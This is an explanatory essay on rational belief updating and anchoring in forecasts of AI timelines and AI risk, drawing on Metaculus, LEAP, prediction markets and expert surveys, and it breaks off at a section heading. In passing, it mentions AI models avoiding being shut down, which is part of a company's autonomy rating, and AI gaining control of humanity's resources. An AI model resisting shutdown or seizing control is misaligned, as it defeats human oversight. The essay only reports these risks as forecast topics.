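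A good probability forecast already includes whatever the forecaster expects to learn. If she is sure that next month's news will raise her forecast from 30% to 40%, she should say 40% now. Her forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts she might make next month, weighted by how likely she is to make each one.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, give the example of tossing a fair coin twice. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%. It rises to 50% after a head and falls to 0% after a tail, and the average of the two is 25%:

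0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 0% = 25%

The forecast is certain to change, but nobody can know in advance which way it will go.

Now suppose someone moves only 40% as far as he should after the first toss, then learns the answer after the second.

| First toss | Correct forecast | His forecast | Average next revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 50% | 35% | +15 points |
| Tail | 0% | 15% | −15 points |

A forecaster who revises too little in response to new information will, on average, have to revise again in the same direction. Real forecasters have often shown this pattern. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, checked whether successive revisions to forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices were correlated, which they should not be. He found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests.

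Augenblick and Rabin propose another test, which squares each change in a probability and adds up the squares. If a good forecaster starts at probability *p* and eventually learns the answer, the total should average *p* × (1 − *p*). In the coin example that is 0.19, while the person who moves only 40% of the way averages 0.16. When they applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, the total was 20% too high, meaning those forecasters moved too much. Prices on Betfair, a sports betting exchange, moved by about the right amount.

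Metaculus forecasts do not show day-to-day momentum either. *Is Metaculus slow to update?* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that when a forecast moved one day, it tended to move in the opposite direction the next. A single odd forecast, corrected by later ones, could produce this pattern, so the result does not rule out a slow drift over months.

### When a run of revisions proves little

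Even a perfect forecaster can expect to revise in one direction more often than the other. In January 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as French president. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) uses this case to explain why any forecast other than 50% has a likely direction of change. If the answer arrives all at once, there is a 60% chance that the forecast rises by 40 points and a 40% chance that it falls by 60, so the average change is zero. Counting upward and downward revisions without considering their size can therefore make a good forecaster look biased.

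The imbalance is much greater for an event that could happen at any time. A commenter on *You should update by ±1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* imagines a 50% chance of disaster, spread evenly over the next ten years. Each week without a disaster lowers the forecast by about 0.1 percentage points on average, and only the disaster raises it, so a forecaster could be right to revise downwards 500 times in a row.

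Median arrival dates also drift for this reason. Suppose a technology that has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each year, and the median wait is ten years. In 2026 the median date is 2036. If a year passes without the technology, the median becomes 2037, even though the forecaster has learned only that it did not arrive. When a median date stays the same for a year, forecasters must have become slightly more optimistic about the pace of progress.

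Augenblick and Rabin also prove that, for any sequence of expected values, there are circumstances in which a rational forecaster would be very likely to produce it, so a single series can't show that someone was irrational. Today's forecast should match the average of possible future forecasts, which need not continue the trend of past revisions. People who notice a trend in their own revisions may be tempted to jump to where it seems to be heading, which *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* calls an understandable mistake.

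### Metaculus dates for general AI

Metaculus has asked about two levels of general AI for years. "Weakly general" AI must be a single system that can, among other things, solve the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stricter question also requires robotic skills, such as assembling a car from instructions, and success in a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine. The table's dates up to 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The later ones come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a more recent list of Metaculus questions, and a copy on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site.

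| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not given |
| Mid-2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | not given |
| February 2026 | not given | April 2033 |
| Mid to late 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The medians fell by about 17 and 26 years between mid-2022 and July 2023, during which time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 13-year shift in the AI Impacts survey happened over roughly the same period. But the number of people forecasting weakly general AI grew from about 20 in 2020 to 747 in 2023. If the newcomers expected AI sooner than the earlier forecasters did, the median could have fallen by many years without anyone changing their mind.

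The forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later over the next two years. Since 24 months had passed, the expected wait still shortened, from 30 months to 22. The date for general AI also moved later, then moved more than two years earlier during 2026. If forecasters had still been absorbing the news of 2022 and 2023 too slowly, both dates should have kept getting earlier. The changes look more like responses to the passage of time and to new evidence than one long, slow adjustment.

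### The Riemann forecast

Forecasts of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis changed more steadily. In July 2025 the Metaculus median was April 2044, according to the related questions listed beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). It was still in the 2040s in July 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 6 October OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. Even so, the median was 2035 days before the proof appeared on 20 November (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*).

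Forecasters had moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Mowshowitz points out that many people don't return to the site to update their old forecasts. This probably explains part of the delay, and the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

A median forecast can lag behind the evidence even when everyone who revises their forecast revises it fully. Suppose 100 people forecast 2044 and 40 of them switch to 2030. The median stays at 2044 until another 11 switch, when it drops to 2030. The median lags in this example because some people revised late, not because anyone revised too little. To test for present-anchoring, researchers would need the history of each person's forecasts and should count only people who had recently reconsidered them.

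### How accurate Metaculus has been

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions in the Metaculus AI progress tournament had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and measures of publishing, and across all 69 questions they showed no overall bias towards predicting too much or too little progress. Someone who checked only the benchmarks would have concluded that the forecasters were too cautious about AI in general. But many of the other questions were poor measures of AI progress. One concerned a ranking of supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations rather than train AI models.

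Metaculus forecasters have also been less accurate on AI than on other subjects. At one point, the site's track record showed an average Brier score of 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 on AI questions, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time. AI questions may be harder, and a Brier score does not show whether forecasters expected too much or too little. On the AI questions resolved by mid-2021, they had, if anything, expected slightly too much progress.

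### What else moves market prices

Traders can profit by correcting a bad price, but they may have to wait years to be paid. Suppose a "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens by the end of 2035, a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't, and a savings account pays 4% a year. A dollar received in nine years is worth about 70 cents today, so a trader who puts the chance of the event at 5% would pay at most 67 cents for "no". She does better to leave her money in the bank unless "yes" costs more than 33 cents.

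The same delay can lower the price of a likely event, since a trader who puts the chance at 90% would pay at most 63 cents. A long-range forecast can therefore look too high or too low even when traders have no bias. Platforms can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money traders have staked.

Traders also gain little by correcting small probabilities. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* lists the trades on a Polymarket question that attracted about 1,000 traders. One trader sold 1,750 "no" shares at 99.9 cents each. Anyone buying that many at the same price would have risked almost $1,750 to gain $1.75.

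In November 2026, the price on Kalshi implied a 5% chance that someone would settle P versus NP, perhaps the most important open problem in computer science, before 2028. Within a week, the implied chance had passed 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low. A good forecaster who starts at 5% should have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%, because otherwise the average future forecast would be above 5%. Such jumps should therefore be rare, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also a rare event.

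Mowshowitz also thought that a 16% chance of a verified answer within 37 days was too high, while the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low. The cost of waiting could explain some of the low prices for later years, but not the 16%.

When few people trade, one person's bet can change the price. In Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, the chance of a joint human and AI proof fell from 20% to 8%. Between those two readings, only four more people joined the market and traders bet only about 80 more units of Manifold's play money, so the fall is weak evidence that opinion about AI changed. The market's rules also require publication in a prestigious journal, so traders who bet on "no proof" could win even if someone finds a proof but it isn't published in one.

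Rules like that can matter as much as beliefs about AI. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement. Another would not bet because the answer depended on agreement among industry experts, whom the trader considered biased. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of traders put a 76% chance on an AI meeting the Metaculus criteria when the market's creator would not be comfortable calling it AGI.

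The best-known Kalshi and Polymarket questions about AGI are about whether OpenAI will announce it. The company could have commercial or legal reasons to announce it early or not at all. The Information, a technology news site, reported in late 2025 that traders gave an announcement in 2026 an 11% to 15% chance. In early June the Polymarket price still implied 12%, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. If an announcement were equally likely at any time, a 12% chance in January should have fallen to about 7% by then. Traders may have become more optimistic, or too few may have thought the remaining profit was worth pursuing. ClearMarket also notes that the rules rely on several sources but don't specify which one decides if they disagree.

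### LEAP after nine months

LEAP avoids some of these problems by asking the same people the same question again. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each panellist gave a probability for every level, and the Forecasting Research Institute used these to calculate an expected level. The averages below cover people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

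| Group | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

New participants cannot explain these changes, and neither can the passage of time, since the deadline stayed at 2040. About 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century.

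The superforecasters started lower than the experts and closed about half the gap. They may have given too little weight to the evidence available in 2025, or been more surprised than the experts by what followed. One revision is not enough to tell which. If they are still adjusting too slowly, their average should tend to rise again the next time they answer the question for LEAP.

The panel still expects AGI much later than Metaculus forecasters do. In the later survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this to happen by 2050. That is about 20 years after the Metaculus median for general AI, even though LEAP's definition does not require robotics. The two questions differ in other ways, but those differences probably don't account for a 20-year gap.

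### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, later moved his median for AGI from 2028 to 2029. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, some newspapers reported a larger delay because they compared the group's earlier most likely year with its new median. The most likely year can be well before the median when a forecaster thinks AGI could also arrive much later.

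The group's forecasts then moved sharply the other way, toward earlier dates. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the group's forecasters now expected such an AI in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

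The largest single reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as the historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which is about 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given under a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

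A result that surprising should change a forecast a great deal, if the measurement is right. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3 the same calculation gives an AI effect of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues also compared several simple extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These relied on many of the same recent months, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If those months were a temporary spurt, the group will have overreacted.

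### New models and surprises

A new model should change a forecast only if it is better or worse than the forecaster expected. In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described many people becoming much more worried about AI after trying a new model such as GPT-4. This makes sense for people who did not expect AI to improve so soon, but someone who expected a better model should already have taken it into account.

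A group that only reacted to each release would keep moving its dates earlier, because new models are usually better than old ones. The AI Futures Project and the Metaculus community also moved their dates later while companies were releasing better models, so neither was only reacting to releases. The AI Futures Project had also written down how fast it expected AI to be speeding up research, so readers can see that its November revision came after the actual pace differed from that forecast. It is harder to judge whether the revision was the right size.

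The same person can overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, according to research by Augenblick and colleagues described in the University of Bonn's *Belief updating*. Forecasters might therefore revise their predictions too much after a routine AI release and too little after a breakthrough, and an average over both would hide the errors.

LEAP has the data for a better test, because many of its panellists also forecast benchmark scores. Panellists who were most surprised by the scores should have raised their forecasts of AI's impact the most. If those who had predicted the scores correctly raised their impact forecasts just as much, they were probably reacting to the new models themselves.

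## Forecasts of AI risk

In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's impact more than any other group on the panel. About 70% of them still expected its overall effect on the US over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. People who expect more from AI don't necessarily think it is more dangerous, because a forecast of AI risk combines three judgements: what AI will be able to do, how far that raises the chance of harm, and how society will respond. A simple version multiplies them:

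risk = C × H × F

A forecast can underestimate AI's abilities and still overestimate its risk, because the risk also depends on how harmful those abilities would be and how well people guard against them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI reaches some dangerous level of ability by a given date, a 10% chance that this would cause a catastrophe if nobody acted to prevent it, and a 20% chance that preventive measures fail. Multiplied together, these give a 1% risk. If the evidence supported a 90% chance of AI reaching that level and the other two numbers were right, the risk was 1.8% and the forecast was too low. But if the evidence also supported only a 5% chance that preventive measures fail, the risk was 0.45% and the forecast was too high.

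A forecaster may anchor all three judgements to the present, basing C on what today's models can do, H on the fact that AI has never caused a catastrophe, and F on today's laws and safeguards. Anchoring F could make the risk estimate too high if governments later do more than they do now, or too low if today's safeguards fail.

### What AI will be able to do

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters about AI and biological risk. Participants forecast when AI would match a leading team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 model had reached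 that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Because the result came so soon, some of the forecasters probably had an outdated idea of what AI could already do. The study therefore does not show that they would have underestimated future progress if they had known the current state of AI.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast OpenAI's own risk ratings, which ran from low to critical in four categories. Epoch AI reports that the median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, and 65% for model autonomy, which includes the ability to avoid being shut down. Both ratings rose. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating would rise from medium to high, and it also rose. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, so forecasts for it could not be scored.

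Events with a 30% chance happen often, so the respondents' reasons are more informative than the fact that their forecast missed. Many argued that AI would struggle to devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI's writer thinks they were right. But a model could earn the high rating another way, by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents did not expect that. Some may also have thought that OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher rating, a judgement about the company rather than about AI. The respondents took the dangers of AI seriously, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

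Forecasters made the opposite error about a trial in the same field. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. Before the results came in, 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three main tasks.

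| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between novices' results with and without AI was small enough to be chance. AI had done better than experts expected on a test about laboratory work, but it was less help than expected to novices doing that work. Concern about AI and biological weapons may have contributed to the high forecasts, but it can't fully explain them, because forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do without AI.

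After learning the trial's results, the forecasters gave a median forecast that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Given how fast AI has been improving, these forecasts look anchored on the trial's result of 5.2%, which represents only about four people. But the forecasters had also just learned that AI made no measurable difference in the trial, which was a good reason to expect less from it.

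### From ability to harm

In the biological study, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. AI had already matched them, so experts who took their own answers literally should have moved to 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later asked a different group about a similar event, the median was still 0.3%.

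The two groups may simply have disagreed, or the 1.5% may have reflected more than the danger of this one ability. Someone who expects a milestone after 2030 but has to imagine it by early 2026 will probably imagine faster progress in the rest of AI too. The trial also gave people a reason to doubt that good test scores lead directly to harm. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing its results, 26 lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

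### The argument from base rates

Sceptics often start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. AI has never caused a global catastrophe, and very few things of any kind have, so they conclude that the chance is small. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such an empty record into a number. After *n* years without an event, and with no other information, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is:

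*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Our species has survived for roughly 300,000 years, which gives a chance of about 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000, that it goes extinct in the 74 years between 2026 and 2100. Counting only the 70 years since the workshop that founded AI as a field gives a chance of 51%. Neither number is a sensible forecast. The long record consists almost entirely of years without AI, and nobody could have recorded an earlier extinction of our species. The short record contains so little information that the result mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption.

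Freitas Groff (2023) found a similar spread when he compared different reference classes, or sets of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. The estimated chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimated chance that AGI would control the resources humans control now was much higher, between 5% and 60%.

People who worry more about AI reply that a new ability changes the reference class. In 1945, for example, people could learn very little about the danger of nuclear weapons from the centuries without a nuclear war. If AI becomes better than people at most kinds of thinking, the years before may be a poor guide to the years after. Sceptics can answer that people have said the same of many technologies that turned out to be manageable, so anyone who claims AI is different has to explain how it would cause a catastrophe.

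Showing that the sceptics' low estimates are anchored on the present requires knowing what estimates the evidence supports. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that people who start with different beliefs about the probability of an asteroid impact will converge as they gather more data, but that their estimates for an unprecedented catastrophe will continue to depend on their starting beliefs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not rely on such estimates. Defenders of the estimates say that the numbers still help people state exactly what they expect and reason about events without clear precedents.

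Forecasts of AI risk also depend on what people picture when they think of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 0% to almost 100%, and describes two camps of experts, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Someone who pictures a tool may be anchored on the form AI has taken so far, or may have good reasons to think companies will keep it that way. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that analysts can only assign probabilities to harms they have thought of. An estimate of total risk based on familiar dangers can therefore be too low even if the estimate for each danger is right.

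### Sceptical and concerned forecasters

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The superforecasters also expected slower progress on benchmarks, but a survey after the tournament suggests that this explains only part of the gap. When superforecasters assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' estimate with that assumption was therefore still half the experts' estimate without it.

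Many participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because people live in so many remote places. That argument is much weaker for smaller disasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, more than five times their estimate for extinction. Participants may also have anchored on the seven earlier estimates of the risk listed in the background material, four of which were 5%.

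For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 sceptical and 11 concerned forecasters discuss, over eight weeks in 2023, the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

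The groups disagreed more about how soon harm would follow. The table shows the median chance each group gave to at least one of extinction, the loss of half the population, or a severe fall in well-being. The rows do not sum to the totals because the figures are medians.

| Period | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
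| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as "somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly". The concerned group also reasoned from the past, but started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

The sceptics also gave reasons for expecting delay. They thought some important tasks would still need people, robots would improve more slowly than software, and businesses would take time to adopt AI. These could be sound reasons or ways of defending a starting assumption, and the study had no experiment that could distinguish between these.

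A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found a similar divide between eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The experts gave a 20.5% chance, and the superforecasters 18%, that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029 if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. But they disagreed strongly about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed the acceleration had happened. With so few participants, the exact figures are unreliable, but the dispute was clearly about what fast progress would do to the world.

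### Accuracy on short-range questions

Forecasters' accuracy so far does not settle such disputes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' scores on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of risk than the least accurate.

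This was a weak test. Participants scored about equally well, which makes any link between accuracy and perceived danger hard to detect. Many of the resolved questions were also about other subjects, such as climate technology or nuclear weapons, so a forecaster who was right about AI benchmarks could have lost that advantage by being wrong about hydrogen prices. Still, the test doesn't support the claim that better forecasters see either more or less danger from AI.

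Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. This group also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. In principle, this could keep a sceptic's estimate too low as easily as it keeps a worried person's too high.

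*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) nevertheless prefers the superforecasters' estimates of biological catastrophe to the experts', partly because people with lower estimates of catastrophic risk were better at predicting what other participants would say. But someone can predict other forecasters well without predicting the world well, and superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other.

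### How society will respond

Expectations about safeguards can change a risk forecast as much as expectations about AI. In the biological study, the experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.25% when they assumed that AI would let half of non-experts carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed better protection against misuse of AI models and legally required checks on orders for genetic material. The experts therefore thought that these measures would remove about 89% of the added risk:

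(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.89

Society's response to an advance in AI can affect risk forecasts more than the advance itself. Six of Rosenberg and colleagues' concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, even though the model was also evidence that AI was advancing quickly. Sceptics expected more restraint, with a median estimate of a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, because of cost, collective decisions or some other reason, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

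People can also expect too strong a public reaction. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. A few predicted more than 5%, some because they expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public. They may have assumed that others would soon share their concerns.

Present concern might also have raised the estimates in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, though nobody can check them yet. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of these at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes within five years if things continue as they are. Assuming practical safeguards, they gave only five a chance above 10%. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸,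 or 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance implied by the experts' answers is lower, and it depends heavily on what counts as catastrophic. But people who consider dangers one at a time may not notice how much total risk their answers imply.

### LEAP's risk forecasts

LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, collected forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

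| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts with high and low estimates agreed that faster progress would leave less time for governments and society to adapt. Someone who underestimates the pace of AI may therefore also overestimate how well people will cope with it.

The table also shows how much misjudging the speed of progress could change a risk estimate. Suppose a forecaster accepts the table's figures for 2100, gives rapid progress a 20% chance and, for simplicity, treats slow progress as the only alternative. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If she triples the chance of rapid progress to 60%, her estimate less than doubles, to 6.8%. Someone who thinks the risk is far higher than that has to disagree with the experts about how risky rapid progress would be.

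The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely than extinction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the public gave 35%. The superforecasters had been very sceptical about extinction, but they gave the highest estimate for these smaller disasters, with a median of 70%.

Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not resolve the forecast, because Anthropic had already released both models. But people who assumed that governments would not intervene would not have expected such a strong measure.

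Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The last column of the table extends that growth rate.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Recent growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

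Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median forecast for 2031 is well below the trend. The experts seem to have discounted the trend heavily while expecting AI to help criminals more than their victims. Discounting it may be sensible, since two years' figures are a poor guide to growth over the next six, and reported losses depend partly on how many victims contact the FBI. Unlike estimates of extinction risk, these forecasts can soon be checked against the FBI's annual figures.

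## Question formats that reduce anchoring

LEAP's experts forecast cybercrime losses for 2026, 2028 and 2031. If they answered in that order, each forecast could have become the starting point for the next, and a small shortfall in the first could have grown by the last. Question writers can change the order, what forecasters see beforehand and what they must explain afterwards. Most of the evidence for such changes comes from studies using graphs, prices and general-knowledge questions. Researchers have tried several of these changes on AI questions, but usually to see whether the answers change, not whether they become more accurate.

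### Forecasting the furthest date first

Theocharis and Harvey (2015), in *Order effects in judgmental forecasting*, tested the effect of forecasting order on 120 students who had passed statistics courses. Each student saw graphs of 35 daily values and clicked where they expected the next five to fall. Half worked forwards from day 36 to day 40, and the others forecast day 40 first and then the days before it. A second experiment, with another 120 students, used noisier graphs. In the table, k is again the forecast slope divided by the true slope.

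| Graph | True slope | Nearest day first | k | Furthest day first | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.59 | 4.9 | 0.99 |
| Cycle turning down | −20.5 | −2.1 | 0.10 | −13.6 | 0.66 |
| Rising line, noisier | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| Cycle turning down, noisier | −60.5 | −11.4 | 0.19 | −22.6 | 0.37 |

Forecasting the furthest day first reduced trend damping on both rising and falling series, so it did more than push forecasts upwards. On the noisier rising series, the difference in slope was not statistically significant, although forecasts for the furthest day were still more accurate.

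Theocharis and Harvey give two possible reasons. People who work forwards use each forecast as the anchor for the next, so their errors build up, whereas someone who has already forecast day 40 only has to fill a gap. Starting with the hardest forecast may also have made students think harder, since the five forecasts took them about 14 seconds instead of 10. If extra effort was the main cause, other ways of slowing people down might also work.

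The technique did not improve forecasts for the nearest day, or forecasts from graphs that had no pattern. Theocharis and Harvey recommend it only when people make at least four or five forecasts from the same series, but many AI surveys ask for only two or three. They tested it on artificial graphs, not AI forecasts.

The distant forecast can also become an anchor. In the first experiment, the cycle rose briefly before it fell. Students who worked backwards from their low forecast for day 40 forecast values that were too low for the earlier days, and did worse than students who forecast day 40 and then worked forwards from day 36.

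### Asking for the extremes before the median

The Sheffield elicitation framework is a procedure for interviewing experts, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. In one version, the expert first gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median, then the quartiles. An expert who starts with the median instead may move too little from it in both directions and so give too narrow a range. Afterwards, a facilitator shows the expert the resulting probability curve and asks whether it matches their beliefs.

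In experiments with general-knowledge questions, people gave better ranges when they considered the low and high ends separately. Evidence is mixed on whether to ask for the extremes before the median, and nobody seems to have tested that order on AI forecasts. The full procedure requires a trained facilitator and a lot of time, though survey software could ask the questions in the same order.

When a question asks about an AI record, the lowest plausible value for next year is the current record, because the best score so far can't fall. Asking for the low end first would therefore make forecasters start from the present, which the technique is meant to avoid. Asking for the high end first may be better, though a very high first number could make the median too high.

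### Showing the whole trend

A question that supplies one current figure gives forecasters an anchor, and that figure may be outdated, as it was in the AI Digest survey's revenue question. The alternative is to show the full series, with dates, on a logarithmic scale. Logarithmic graphs helped people forecast epidemics, provided they could read the axis.

Theochari (2013) found in *Judgmental Forecasting from Graphs and from Experience* that longer series also helped students forecast several kinds of artificial data. Wagenaar and Timmers' students did worse with more data points, but those points divided the same growth into more steps rather than showing more history. A survey designer could follow both findings by showing one value a year for many years instead of one a month for the latest year.

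The style of a graph can also affect anchoring. In one experiment, students forecast hurricane numbers, which had no trend. Their first forecast was closer to the latest figure when a line joined the points than when the graph showed only points.

A straight trend on a logarithmic graph can also become an anchor, because it is so easy to extend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on the graph. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. The distortion should therefore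 matter less for forecasts that start from today's models, unless the forecaster estimates the trend partly from that range.

### Supplying mechanical forecasts

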